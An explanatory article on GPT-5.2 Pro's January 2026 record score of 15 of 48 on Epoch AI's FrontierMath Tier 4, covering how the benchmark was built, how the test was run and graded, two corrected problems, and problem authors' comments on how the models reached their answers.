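# GPT-5.2 Pro's January 2026 record on FrontierMath Tier 4

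## What is FrontierMath Tier 4, and what happened in January 2026?

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, uses to test AI models. In January 2026 the set held 50 problems, 48 of them private. On 23 January Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 15 of the 48 private problems, or 31%. The best earlier score was 19%, by Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Four of the 15 were problems no model had solved before, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch AI has since corrected the problem set, and by September 2026 AI models had solved every problem in it.

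### Epoch AI and the origin of FrontierMath

Epoch AI began in 2021 as a group of volunteers who collected data on machine learning models. According to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*, its goal is to improve society's understanding of what drives AI, how fast it advances and what effects it has. As part of that work, it builds and runs benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them, so that people can compare models.

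By late 2024, the usual mathematics benchmarks were close to saturation, the point at which the best models score so near 100% that a test no longer distinguishes them. Top models scored above 90% on GSM-8K and MATH, two widely used collections of school and competition problems. In *FrontierMath*, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) announced a replacement on 8 November 2024, with problems by more than 60 mathematicians. They tested six leading models on an early version, and none solved more than 2% of the problems, even though the models had plenty of room to think and could write and run Python code.

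Each problem had to be new and unpublished, with an answer that a computer program could check. In practice, the answer is a whole number or some other exact object, such as a matrix or a symbolic expression. Problems also had to be "guessproof", meaning that someone who had not done the mathematics should have less than a 1% chance of guessing the answer. These rules make scoring easy and objective, but the program checks only the final answer, so a model that reaches it by a faulty argument gets full credit.

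Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, later explained the choice of mathematics in *What is Epoch?* (2025), writing that a hard benchmark in the subject would help clarify how far AI can solve difficult, new reasoning problems. OpenAI commissioned and paid for the benchmark.

### Tiers, versions and private problems

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that version 1 of the full collection has 350 problems, with 300 in Tiers 1 to 3 and 50 in Tier 4. Version 2, the corrected set from June 2026, has 43 problems in Tier 4. All Tier 4 scores from before that date, including the 31%, are version 1 scores.

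The table below compares the tiers. The sizes of Tiers 1 to 3 are calculated from the shares in Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*. The working times come from a secondary source, systems-analysis.ru's *FrontierMath*, and are rough judgements of difficulty rather than measured times.

| Tier | Level | Problems in version 1 | Time a suitable expert might need |
|---|---|---|---|
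| 1 | Advanced undergraduate or hard competition | about 60 | several hours |
| 2 | Graduate | about 120 | a day or more |
| 3 | Early research | about 120 | several days |
| 4 | Research | 50 | several days to several weeks |

Epoch AI has published ten problems from Tiers 1 to 3 and two from Tier 4 as samples. It keeps the rest private and reports scores on those, because developers train models on text, much of it from the internet. If a problem and its solution circulate online, they may end up in the training text, and a model could then recall the answer rather than solving the problem.

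OpenAI's role as funder raises a similar worry. It has 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions. Epoch AI kept back the other 20, called the held-out set, which can be used to check for over-fitting. Over-fitting here means doing better on problems a developer has had access to than on equally hard problems the developer has not seen.

### How mathematicians wrote Tier 4

Tier 4 dates from the first half of 2025. Most of the people who wrote its problems were professors or postdoctoral researchers, and Epoch AI had some trouble recruiting them. Early that year, it wrote to mathematicians offering money for problems. Many either did not find the message credible or were not interested in the payment, according to *Mathematicians interact with AI, July 2025 update* (Asok, 2025), which Aravind Asok wrote with input from five other mathematicians. To speed up the process, Epoch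 AI held a two-day symposium in Berkeley, California, in May 2025, with about 30 participants.

Epoch AI asked each participant to bring a problem that tested mastery of a technique from their own research. The answer had to be definite, checkable by computer and hard to guess. Any computation in the solution had to run in under an hour on standard hardware. Participants then worked in groups by field: number theory, analysis, algebraic geometry, topology and geometry, and combinatorics.

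They spent most of the first day trying their drafts on existing models, which solved some of them. In some of those cases, Asok writes, the model's displayed reasoning showed that it had solved a much simpler related problem that happened to have the same answer. This gave the writers a better idea of what "guessproof" had to mean, and they revised their problems or threw them out. They tested mainly against o4-mini, then one of OpenAI's newest reasoning models (models that work through a long chain of intermediate steps before answering). Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI* reported a reward of $7,500 for each problem that o4-mini could not solve.

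Bartosz Naskręcki of Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań, who contributed a problem, described it to Research in Poland (2025). Its answer is a very large number, and the written solution runs to 13 pages of dense mathematics. He thought even a mathematician with a doctorate would need at least a month to find an approach, and he doubted anyone could solve all 50 problems.

The problem writers kept problems that the models of spring 2025 got wrong, so those models were bound to do badly on the finished set, however hard it was for humans. This selection doesn't diminish the mathematics in the problems, but it makes a low starting score weaker evidence of difficulty than it seems.

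Most participants did not think of their problems as research problems. Researchers usually don't know in advance whether a question has an answer they can reach, but every question here had one. Asok reports that many participants said openly that solving their problem would not show that a model understood the mathematics.

### The launch and what people expected

Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025. The best model on the day of the announcement was o4-mini at its high setting, which scored 6.25%, according to *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*, a question on the forecasting site Manifold. That is three of 48 problems. On 16 July, Wolf (2025) reported in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* that most leading models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, had solved none.

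Predictions about how long AI would take to solve the problems varied widely, and some of the best-known remarks concern the original collection and were made months before Tier 4 existed. In November 2024 the Fields medallist Terence Tao looked at some of the collection's research-level problems. He thought that in the near term, without a real specialist, the only way to solve them was to combine a semi-expert, such as a graduate student in a related field, with AI and algebra software. Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, said that the ones he saw were outside his area and that he had no idea how to solve them.

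The mathematicians who had tested o4-mini in Berkeley were less confident that the problems would remain difficult for AI. In June 2025 Scientific American quoted Ken Ono, a number theorist at the University of Virginia, a judge at the symposium and a paid consultant to Epoch AI. Ono had given the model what he considered a good doctoral-level question, and it produced a correct solution in about ten minutes. He compared working with it to having a "strong collaborator". Asok gave a less enthusiastic account a month later, writing that the models were impressive at finding literature and doing standard computations but showed no aptitude for geometric reasoning and stalled on combinatorics problems that needed several steps and some ingenuity. Asok advised caution about extrapolating to research.

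Igor Pak of UCLA, whom Wolf quoted in July 2025, expected some problems to be solved within five or ten years and thought others might remain unsolved for fifty. Naskręcki predicted on 11 September 2025 that AI would solve most of Tier 4 in two to three years, but it took about one year.

Scores had started to climb by then. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* reports that Google's model reached 10%. In October 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro reached 13%, but a single percentage can mislead. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro. The model solved six problems in each run, but not the same six, and solved eight across both. The share of problems solved in a single attempt is called pass@1, and the share solved at least once in N attempts is pass@N. GPT-5 Pro's pass@1 was 13% in each run, and its pass@2 was 17%.

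Epoch AI also keeps a solved-ever count, the number of problems that any model has solved in any run, which it jokingly calls "pass@the-kitchen-sink". The count was nine after the October runs and 13 just before the GPT-5.2 Pro test. It can only go up, and it rises with the number of attempts as well as the models' ability.

### What humans score

Tier 4 has no human score. The closest comparison is a competition that Epoch AI held at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2025, using 23 problems from Tiers 1 to 3. About 40 very strong undergraduates and subject experts competed in eight teams of four or five. They had four and a half hours and could use the internet, but not generative AI. The teams averaged 19%, with most between 13% and 26%. About 35% of the problems were solved by at least one team. The model o4-mini, at its medium setting, solved five of the 23, or 22%.

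This is a loose measurement even for the lower tiers. No team had specialists in all four of the advanced fields tested, which probably lowered the average. The combined score of 35% favors the humans, because it gives them up to eight attempts at each problem and the model only one. Tier 3 also supplied 70% of the competition's problems, compared with 40% of Tiers 1 to 3 as a whole. Adjusting for that difference raises the human average to about 30% and the combined score to about 52%. But the same adjustment would put o4-mini at about 37%, when it actually scored 19% on the full benchmark, so Epoch AI did not put much trust in the adjustment. Its best guess for a human baseline was between 30% and 50%.

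Some of these figures also appear in the Tier 4 results by coincidence. Gemini 3 Pro's earlier record was also 19%, and after the January test, 35% of the Tier 4 problems had been solved at least once. The matching figures describe different problems, so they don't show whether GPT-5.2 Pro was better or worse than a team of mathematicians.

### GPT-5.2

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025 in three versions. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) presents Instant as the fast version for everyday use and Thinking as the one for longer and more complex work. Pro is for difficult questions where a better answer is worth the wait. Developers who use the models through OpenAI's programming interface (API) pay twelve times as much for Pro as for Thinking for the same amount of text.

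Developers can also set each version's reasoning effort, which controls how much the model computes before it answers. GPT-5.2 added a top level, xhigh (extra high), for both Thinking and Pro. The same model can do noticeably worse at a lower setting, so a score applies only to the setting at which the model was tested.

At launch, OpenAI reported a Tier 4 score of 14.6% for GPT-5.2 Thinking at maximum effort with a Python tool, compared with 12.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.1 Thinking. On 48 problems, that is an improvement from six solved to seven. The gain on Tiers 1 to 3 was larger, from 31.0% to 40.3%. OpenAI's companion article, *Advancing science and math with GPT‑5.2* (2025), said that progress on benchmarks like FrontierMath reflected "stronger general reasoning and abstraction" and not a narrow skill, though the Tier 4 figures gave that claim little support at the time.

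OpenAI's launch tables had no FrontierMath score for GPT-5.2 Pro. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* reported that Epoch AI had tested GPT-5.2 at xhigh and got 17%, which was still below Gemini 3 Pro's score. When Epoch tried to test Pro, it ran into timeouts between OpenAI's API and Epoch's scaffold, the software that normally gives a model the prompt, tools and token limit (a cap on how much text it may process) and collects its answer. Epoch's staff therefore entered the problems by hand on the ChatGPT website. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of the 13 problems that at least one model had solved before and four that none had, which raised the total number of problems solved by any model to 17.

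## How did Epoch AI run the test and count the score?

Epoch AI has published the full details of its standard procedure, which uses the scaffold. It wrote only a few sentences about the manual run of GPT-5.2 Pro, so the other details have to come from its descriptions of earlier manual tests.

### The standard procedure

Each problem gets its own conversation. Epoch AI describes the steps as follows:

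1. The scaffold gives the model a fixed set of instructions, the problem, and the type of answer required, such as an integer or a symbolic expression.
2. The model works on the problem in text. It can also write Python code and run it with a tool, for up to 30 seconds at a time.
3. If the conversation reaches 660,000 tokens, the scaffold forces the model to submit an answer in its next message. (Tokens are the pieces of text, often shorter than a word, that language models read and write.) At 1,000,000 tokens the conversation ends, with or without an answer.
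4. The model submits a Python function called answer(), which takes no input and returns the answer.
5. A grading program runs the function, again for up to 30 seconds, and checks the result. A correct answer earns one point, and a wrong or missing answer earns none.

The instructions also recommend starting with a plan, summarizing the findings from time to time and checking the answer against the problem's conditions before submitting it.

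The Python tool keeps nothing from one run to the next, so to continue a calculation, a model has to reload its libraries, redefine its variables and copy in any results it printed earlier. A computation that would take ten minutes has to be split into short pieces or replaced with a faster method. The tool comes with Python's standard library and eight packages for mathematics and scientific computing. It does not include SageMath or Magma, the larger algebra systems that many number theorists use.

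When an answer is too long to write out, the model can submit a function that computes it instead of a plain number. The function must finish running within 30 seconds.

The token limits apply to the model's input as well as its output, so text returned by the Python tool counts too. Until November 2025, the hard limit was 100,000 tokens. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), GPT-5 went over that limit on 3% of the private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and scored 25%. With ten times the budget, it never reached the limit and scored 29%. The conversations that were cut off can't explain the whole difference, since they covered only 3% of the problems, but Epoch raised the limit for all models on 13 November and reran some of the stronger recent ones. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the same instructions and limits for the corrected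 problem set.

### Why Epoch AI switched to the website

Epoch used the website temporarily while it worked on the API timeouts. Google had similar trouble with another setting of the model, GPT-5.2 (xhigh). Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think model evaluation* (2026) has no results for that setting on Codeforces, a programming contest site, because OpenAI's API kept timing out.

Counting the failed problems as wrong, as Epoch could have done, can distort a score badly. When Epoch tested xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, it sent any Tier 4 problem interrupted by a network error or timeout straight to scoring, where it would usually count as wrong. This happened to 8 of the 48 problems, and Grok 4 scored 2%. By January 2026, the scaffold's default was to reject a whole run if more than 2% of the problems failed for technical reasons, so a single failure in a set of 48 (2.1%) would exceed the limit.

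### What was different about the manual run

Epoch AI did not report the prompt it used for GPT-5.2 Pro, whether web search was on, how staff dealt with failed replies, or the effort setting. According to *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*, Pro had two effort levels when it came out, and a higher level could have produced a better score.

The right-hand column of the table below is therefore mostly inference. It describes how Epoch ran other models by hand in October 2025, and Epoch probably tested GPT-5.2 Pro the same way.

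| | Standard scaffold | Manual runs in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | No | Yes |
| Running code | Python tool with Epoch's limits | Tool built into the chat app |
| Length and time | Epoch's token limits | Whatever the developer's app allows |
| Instructions | Long, with advice on planning and checking | Short |
| Collecting answers | Model submits a function | Staff copy the answer from the chat |
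| Repeating the test | Automatic | Staff enter every problem again |

The most detailed account of a manual run is Epoch AI's report on Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which had no API. Four employees entered all 350 FrontierMath problems into the Gemini app over several days, one message per problem. They took a screenshot each time to show that they had selected the right mode, and a colleague checked the screenshots. If the model did not reply, they tried again up to ten times until it did, but nine problems never got a reply.

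To use its usual grading program, Epoch prompted the model to give an explanation followed by an answer() function. In 19 cases the reply did not follow this format. Sometimes the function was missing, had the wrong name, returned the wrong type of object or did not copy properly out of the app. Epoch's staff read these replies and found the right answer in nine. They gave the model credit for all nine, since the format was only for Epoch's convenience. Eight were in Tiers 1 to 3 and one was in Tier 4, where each problem is worth two percentage points.

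Epoch wrote at the time that it would also judge other chat-only models by whether the right answer appeared in the chat. This didn't strictly cover GPT-5.2 Pro, which had an API. But staff working on a website would have run into the same formatting problems, and it would be odd if they had graded more strictly than before.

Web search is the difference most likely to change which problems a model can solve. It can invalidate a test on published problems if the model finds their solutions online. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities* reports that the website version of Grok 4 Heavy often found write-ups of problems it was supposed to solve by itself. Tier 4's private problems should have no write-ups online, and Epoch AI considers searching for mathematical papers a fair way to work on them. However, a paper may contain a formula that the model would otherwise have to derive.

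Results from Tiers 1 to 3 give some evidence of how much web search affects scores. ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system with web search, solved 14 problems there that no other model in Epoch AI's collection of runs had solved. Epoch thought search was the obvious explanation. However, ChatGPT Agent scored 27% in a single run, slightly below the 29% that GPT-5 reached without search. The systems differ in other ways, which limits the comparison, but it gives no sign that search adds a lot to a score. It also doesn't show whether search helped GPT-5.2 Pro against Gemini 3 Pro.

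### GPT-5 Pro, tested both ways

Epoch AI ran GPT-5 Pro twice in October 2025. It did the first run by hand, along with runs of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Grok 4 Heavy, because none of the three models had an API at the time. After OpenAI made GPT-5 Pro available through its API, Epoch did the second run in the scaffold. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each run and eight different problems in total. Deep Think solved five, and Grok 4 Heavy solved fewer.

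GPT-5 Pro solved four problems on the website and four in the scaffold, but only two were the same. The equal totals are mildly reassuring because a large advantage from the website would probably have shown up, though a small one might not have with so few problems solved. The scaffold also still had its old limit of 100,000 tokens, so that test was more restrictive than the one Epoch used in January.

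Models solve different problems even when they repeat a test under identical conditions, so the four mismatched problems shouldn't be attributed to the change of procedure. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 32 times on the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3, always in the scaffold. One run solved 85 problems, two runs together solved 101, and all 32 together solved 134.

Repeating the test is easy with the scaffold but slow by hand. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes ten extra runs of GPT-5.4 (xhigh) that Epoch later did on Tier 4. Doing the same on a website would mean entering problems by hand 480 times. Epoch reported only one manual run for GPT-5.2 Pro, so nobody knows how much its score would vary between runs.

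### Counting the solved problems

GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 problems, including four that no earlier model had solved. The other 11 were among the 13 that earlier models had solved. The two it missed still count as solved by some model, so that total rose from 13 to 17, leaving 31 problems unsolved.

Epoch AI suggested in October that a model has become more reliable if it improves only on problems that some model has solved before, and that solving problems no model has ever solved is better evidence of new ability. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 problems that earlier models had solved, which alone would have given it 23%, more than Gemini 3 Pro's 19%. It also solved four that no model had solved before, which added another eight points. In one run, it solved more problems than all earlier models had solved in all their runs combined.

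### The two faulty problems

During the test, Epoch AI found mistakes in two of the problems and corrected both on 23 January. Epoch explains the mistakes in its log of changes.

One mistake was in the grader, which had marked correct answers as wrong. Epoch still had the models' answers, so it graded them again. GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5 Pro, and GPT-5.2 at its xhigh, high and medium settings each gained a point.

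The other mistake was in the statement of the problem. Regrading couldn't fix this, because the models had been working on the wrong question, so Epoch gave the corrected problem to every model that had scored above 10% on Tier 4. Only GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 (high) solved it. Models at or below 10% did not get another attempt, so some of their scores may be one problem too low.

Epoch named the five models that gained points but did not list their scores before and after. The table below gives reconstructed scores for four of them. GPT-5 Pro's earlier score is the one from October, and the other earlier scores come from a list by Saad Ullah on the website AIGazine, which is not a strong source. The corrected scores are calculated.

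| Model | Before | Points gained | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (xhigh) | 8 (16.7%) | 1 | 9 (18.8%) |
| GPT-5.2 (high) | 7 (14.6%) | 2 | 9 (18.8%) |
| GPT-5.2 (medium) | 7 (14.6%) | 1 | 8 (16.7%) |
| GPT-5 Pro | 6 (12.5%) | 1 | 7 (14.6%) |

If these figures are right, the 17% that The Decoder reported for GPT-5.2 at xhigh was the model's score before the correction. The corrected score is nine problems, the same as Gemini 3 Pro's. The previous best would still be 19%, but Gemini 3 Pro would share it with two settings of GPT-5.2.

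The corrections also make the count of four new problems a little harder to interpret. GPT-5 Pro had answered the misgraded problem correctly before GPT-5.2 Pro was tested, so that problem should be among the 13 solved earlier if Epoch counted with the corrected grades. Epoch did not say where it counted the misstated problem. If it is one of the four new ones, earlier models had failed on it without ever being given a correct version.

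### The other figure, 29.2%

Ullah's undated list gives GPT-5.2 Pro a slightly lower score of 14 out of 48 problems, or 29.2%. This may be the score before the corrections, because the list seems to have the uncorrected scores for the other GPT-5.2 settings. But that doesn't prove the list is early, since uncorrected scores were still in use after Epoch announced the record. The Decoder's report, for example, has the old 17% for GPT-5.2 (xhigh) beside the new 31% for Pro.

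Some result for GPT-5.2 Pro seems to have been public earlier. According to Blockchain News' *GPT-5.2 Pro Achieves Breakthrough Performance in Science and Mathematics*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, praised the model's Tier 4 performance on 31 December 2025, three weeks before Epoch's report. The article gives no figure.

The scores don't quite add up either. GPT-5.2 Pro gained credit for both faulty problems, so if its final 15 includes them, it should have had 13 before the corrections, not 14. Perhaps the staff who graded the manual run had already accepted the answer that the grading program rejected, which would have left only one point to add. Or the 14 may come from a different run. The available evidence doesn't show which explanation, if either, is correct. The discrepancy is one problem, and a score of 14 would still have beaten the previous best by five.

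## How did GPT-5.2 Pro solve the problems, and what did their authors think?

Epoch AI has not published GPT-5.2 Pro's solutions because the problems are private, but it has published short comments by the problems' authors on five of the 15 solved problems. One of the two public Tier 4 sample problems can serve as an example to make these comments easier to follow.

### A sample problem, step by step

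Number theorist Ken Ono, a judge at the Berkeley symposium, wrote the sample problem. It is separate from the private problem of his that GPT-5.2 Pro solved. Yang-Hui He, who was also at the symposium, reprints the sample without a solution in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) and remarks that even other mathematicians can't make sense of the question unless they are experts in number theory. The solution below is a reconstruction that relies on a published theorem.

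The mathematics goes back to January 1920, when Srinivasa Ramanujan wrote to the English mathematician G. H. Hardy about infinite sums that he called mock theta functions. One of them is

F = 1 + q/(1+q)² + q⁴/((1+q)²(1+q²)²) + …

Here q is a complex number (a number of the form a + bi, where i² = −1) of size less than 1. As q approaches certain points on the circle of numbers of size exactly 1, F grows without limit. Ramanujan noticed that a simpler expression, an infinite product called G in Ono's problem, grows in almost the same way near those points. The difference between the two, or at some points their sum, stays finite. He did not give its value, but Amanda Folsom, Ono and Robert Rhoades published an exact formula for it in 2013.

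Ono's problem asks for this finite value at one particular point, but the solver first has to work out which point. It depends on two prime numbers, ℓ₁ and ℓ₂, where ℓ₁ is the smallest prime that meets all of these conditions:

- Dividing ℓ₁ by 4 leaves a remainder of 3.
- Adding the square root of −ℓ₁ to the ordinary fractions gives a number system whose class number is a prime of at least 5. This prime is ℓ₂. (The class number measures how badly unique factorization fails. It is 1 when every whole number of the system factors in only one way.)
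- The powers of ℓ₂ leave every possible remainder except 0 when divided by ℓ₁.
- The curve Y² = X³ − ℓ₁²X has only four points whose coordinates are fractions, counting one point "at infinity".

Nine small primes, starting with 47 and 71, have a suitable class number but fail the last condition because their curves have infinitely many such points. Two others, 131 and 179, meet that condition and have class number 5, but the powers of 5 miss at least half of the remainders. The first prime to meet every condition is 227, which also has class number 5, so ℓ₁ is 227 and ℓ₂ is 5.

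The rest of the solution has four steps:

1. With these primes, q approaches a number whose 20th power is 1. The problem asks for the limit of F − G + F/G − G/F. Both functions grow without limit while their difference stays finite, so F/G and G/F both approach 1 and cancel. Only F − G is left.
2. The 2013 formula gives the limit of F − G as a sum of ten terms. It simplifies to α = 10 − (4 − 2 tan 36°)i, or about 10 − 2.547i.
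3. The solver then needs the minimal polynomial of α, the simplest polynomial with whole-number coefficients that equals zero at α. Writing y for x − 10, it is y⁸ + 144y⁶ + 4576y⁴ + 38144y² + 92416.
4. At x = 227 this polynomial equals 4,931,792,858,591,731,505, and at x = 5 it equals 6,546,641. The problem asks the solver to add the two values, raise the sum to the fourth power and divide by 8, the degree of the field that the polynomial's roots generate. The result is a whole number with 74 digits, about 7.39 × 10⁷³.

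Finding α settles the research question. The last two steps turn α into a single whole number that a program can check, and almost any earlier mistake would change that number. The problem requires knowledge from several parts of number theory and a lot of exact calculation. It doesn't require a new idea from someone who already knows the 2013 theorem, though recognizing that the theorem applies takes expertise. Anyone else would have to rediscover the theorem or solve the problem without it.

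### What a long answer rules out, and what it doesn't

He recalls that every Tier 4 answer had to be one exact number of at least about 20 digits, which is stricter than Epoch's published "guessproof" rule. According to Besiroglu and colleagues, reviewers also check each FrontierMath problem to see that shortcuts and pattern matching can't generally replace understanding the mathematics.

The rule guards well against lucky guesses. In January 2026, Epoch AI found a mistake in the statement of a public problem from the lower tiers. Several models had been answering 281718171540, which was correct for the problem as written. Several models in separate runs would not all get a twelve-digit number right by chance.

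It works less well against a solver who calculates a few easy cases, spots a pattern and never proves it. Here is a made-up example, much easier than anything in FrontierMath. How many ways are there to cover a strip 2 squares high and 100 squares long with dominoes that each cover two squares? A short program can count the ways for small strips:

| Length of strip | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
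| Ways to cover it | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 13 |

From length 3 onward, each number is the sum of the two before it. Continuing to length 100 gives the correct answer, 573,147,844,013,817,084,101, which at 21 digits is too long to guess. The pattern holds because the strip ends in either one upright domino or two flat ones, which leaves a strip of length 99 or 98 to cover. A solver would get full marks without finding this short proof.

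Patterns can also mislead. If you mark some points on a circle and join every pair with a straight line, so that no three lines cross at the same spot, the lines divide the circle into regions. One to five points give 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions, but six points give 31, not 32.

Ono's sample also has a possible shortcut. A solver who didn't know the 2013 theorem could have a computer evaluate F and G very close to the limiting point and estimate α to several dozen decimal places. A standard algorithm could then search for a polynomial with whole-number coefficients that fits the estimate. Epoch's Python tool includes the mpmath package, which has such an algorithm. If the estimate were precise enough, the solver would get the right final number without proving anything about the limit.

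Models do use this kind of method. Epoch AI described how Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think worked on a variant of a public problem from Tiers 1 to 3. The problem is about the stack-sorting map, a procedure for partly sorting a list. Solving it requires a formula that Colin Defant published in 2020, and the rest is a straightforward calculation. In some attempts Deep Think recalled the formula, though it credited the wrong paper in the example Epoch shows. In others it tried to derive the formula, and succeeded only when it calculated the answer for small cases and guessed the general rule. Epoch says that actual FrontierMath problems are less straightforward than this one and are designed to resist this strategy, but that models can be very good at it.

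A correct short answer is even weaker evidence of sound reasoning. In the same evaluation, Epoch gave Deep Think a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad about a snail crossing a board with hidden monsters. Deep Think gave the correct answer, 3, in four of ten attempts, but its reasoning was completely wrong each time. FrontierMath's rules would exclude a question with such a small answer.

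According to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), a model can reach even large or intricate answers through memorization, pattern matching or lucky regularities in the data, so requiring them is only a partial defense against such shortcuts. This should matter a great deal to anyone who wants to know whether the model can prove a theorem, though someone who only wants correct numbers may not care.

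### Knowledge and invention

A model can also save work by knowing more than the problem's author expected. Epoch AI designed FrontierMath to test background knowledge, precise calculation and creativity, but a solver that knows more of the literature has to invent less. One contributor believed that a formula his problem needed had never appeared in print, but a model found it in slides he had written and forgotten.

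In Epoch's data from the lower tiers, each problem's author rated it from 1 to 5 for how much background knowledge, precision and creativity it required. Deep Think did worse on problems rated as needing more background knowledge (a correlation of −0.22) or more precision (−0.24). The correlation with creativity was much weaker (−0.09) and not statistically significant at the 5% level. Epoch took this as evidence that Deep Think had improved mainly in knowledge and accurate calculation. None of the correlations is strong, though, and authors may not agree on what counts as creative. Epoch has not published the same analysis for GPT-5.2 Pro.

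A clearer example came later, when OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before. In a preliminary analysis, Epoch AI found that it had apparently used a 2011 preprint to skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known about the preprint. GPT-5.2 Pro probably had web search in the January test, so it may also have found useful papers, but Epoch didn't report any cases.

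### What the authors said about the January solutions

Epoch AI paraphrased the authors' comments, most in only a sentence or two. The table separates the problems that GPT-5.2 Pro was the first to solve from those that earlier models had solved.

| Author | Field | First model to solve it | Author's reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **New in January** | | | |
| Joel Hass | Low-dimensional topology and geometry | GPT-5.2 Pro | Suggested a harder version, which the model also solved |
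| Dan Romik | Number theory | GPT-5.2 Pro | Impressed |
| **Solved before** | | | |
| Ken Ono | Number theory | GPT-5.2 (xhigh) | Generally favorable, but found the explanation somewhat lacking in rigor |
| Jay Pantone (two problems) | Analytic combinatorics | GPT-5 for one, GPT-5.1 for the other | Both solutions valid, but both used numerical shortcuts he had not intended |

Hass's follow-up is the most informative of these. His problem was in low-dimensional topology, the study of shapes such as knots, surfaces and three-dimensional spaces, where one might expect a language model to have trouble. After GPT-5.2 Pro solved it, Hass suggested a different and more challenging formulation, and the model solved that too. The second success makes it less likely that the first was a fluke of the original wording, but it doesn't settle how the model worked, because a shortcut that solved the first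 version might also solve the second. Epoch did not say what Hass had changed or how many attempts the model needed. The harder version was not part of the benchmark, so it did not count toward the score of 15.

Epoch reported only that Romik "was impressed". He had some basis for comparison, since Epoch had earlier commissioned him to try Deep Think. He gave it two of his own problems in the style of Tier 4. Deep Think solved one by recognizing which known techniques applied and using them without fully justifying them. It failed on the other, which he thought needed more original thinking. The older o3-mini had once solved that problem, which amazed him. Romik concluded that Deep Think could do many delicate tasks but lacked the "originality and deep reasoning capabilities of a good human mathematician".

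Ono criticized the written explanation. The test awards no points for the explanation, so a model has little reason to make it rigorous. An incomplete explanation can mean that the model skipped part of the argument or only that it didn't write it all down, and outsiders can't tell which happened here without seeing the solution. Ono was closer to the AI industry than the other three authors. He had been a paid consultant to Epoch, and according to He, Ono left academia in December 2025 for Axiom, a start-up that develops AI for mathematics. These ties don't make his review wrong, and he did criticize the solution.

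Pantone's comments are the best evidence that the guess-resistance rule has a gap. He works in analytic combinatorics, which uses calculus and complex numbers to study counting problems like the one about dominoes. A natural shortcut in that field is to calculate many terms of a sequence and look for a formula that fits them. Epoch did not say whether the models did this. Pantone accepted both solutions as valid, so they were more than lucky guesses, but the models had avoided some of the work his problems were meant to test, and the grading program could not detect this.

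It is not entirely clear which model's work Ono and Pantone reviewed, because Epoch refers only to "the solution" or "the solutions". GPT-5.2 Pro solved all three of their problems, but other models had solved them first. Pantone may have been describing the work of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. If so, his comments show how those models reached correct answers, but not necessarily how GPT-5.2 Pro did.

News coverage made criticism of the explanations sound more common than it was. The Decoder wrote that "some" mathematicians had criticized a lack of precision in certain explanations. In Epoch's post, only Ono made that criticism, while Pantone objected to the method.

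Epoch published no comments on the other two newly solved problems or on eight of the 11 that earlier models had solved. It also did not say how many authors it had asked or how it chose which comments to publish. The comments are brief but useful, because an author knows the intended solution and can easily spot a departure from it. But they are not a systematic review of the 15 solutions. Two of the five solutions with comments involved shortcuts, and both were to problems by the same author in the same field. This sample is too small to estimate how common shortcuts were in the other ten.

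Judging by other Tier 4 solutions, the methods seem to vary. Deep Think solved five of the problems in 2025, including one by Jonathan Novak that asked for a limit involving random matrices (tables of numbers chosen by chance). Novak said that the model's approach was "identical to what I had in mind". The same argument can solve a fairly large class of problems, so the approach he intended was also a familiar one.

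GPT-5.4 (xhigh) later solved a problem by Bartosz Naskręcki, which has a 13-page solution, in one of 11 runs. In posts quoted in Garry's List's *GPT-5.4 Cracked a 20-Year Math Problem*, Naskręcki wrote that the successful solution was clean and "feels almost human". He said the model had tried a slightly different tactic each time and reached the crucial conclusion only once. He saw this as a sign that the models' reasoning was still fragile, but he expected them to become more reliable.

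### Why one problem stayed unsolved

No model had solved 31 of the problems, and Epoch AI reported an unnamed author's explanation for one of them. He thinks models get his problem wrong because they make a plausible assumption and don't try to prove it. He had encountered the problem in his own research, where he did have to prove things. He suggested that if the models tried to prove the assumption, they might discover that the truth is more subtle.

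This is one person's diagnosis of one problem, and Epoch reported no test of it. A simple test would be to tell a model to prove each assumption before using it and see whether its answer changes.

Deep Think made the same kind of mistake on another problem from the 2024 Olympiad. The problem describes a family of functions f and asks for the largest number of different values that f(r) + f(−r) can take. The answer is 2. In nine of ten attempts, Deep Think answered 1 because it claimed that f(r) + f(−r) is always 0. That is true of many familiar functions, but some functions in this family are exceptions. In the tenth attempt, it found one of the exceptions but didn't prove that 2 was the maximum, relying on a slightly different result that it had made up.

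The habit the author describes may also help models on other problems, because a plausible assumption is often true and taking it for granted saves time. Epoch doesn't ask for a proof in its standard instructions, and the grading program wouldn't check one, so skipping the proof can lower a model's score only if the assumption is false.

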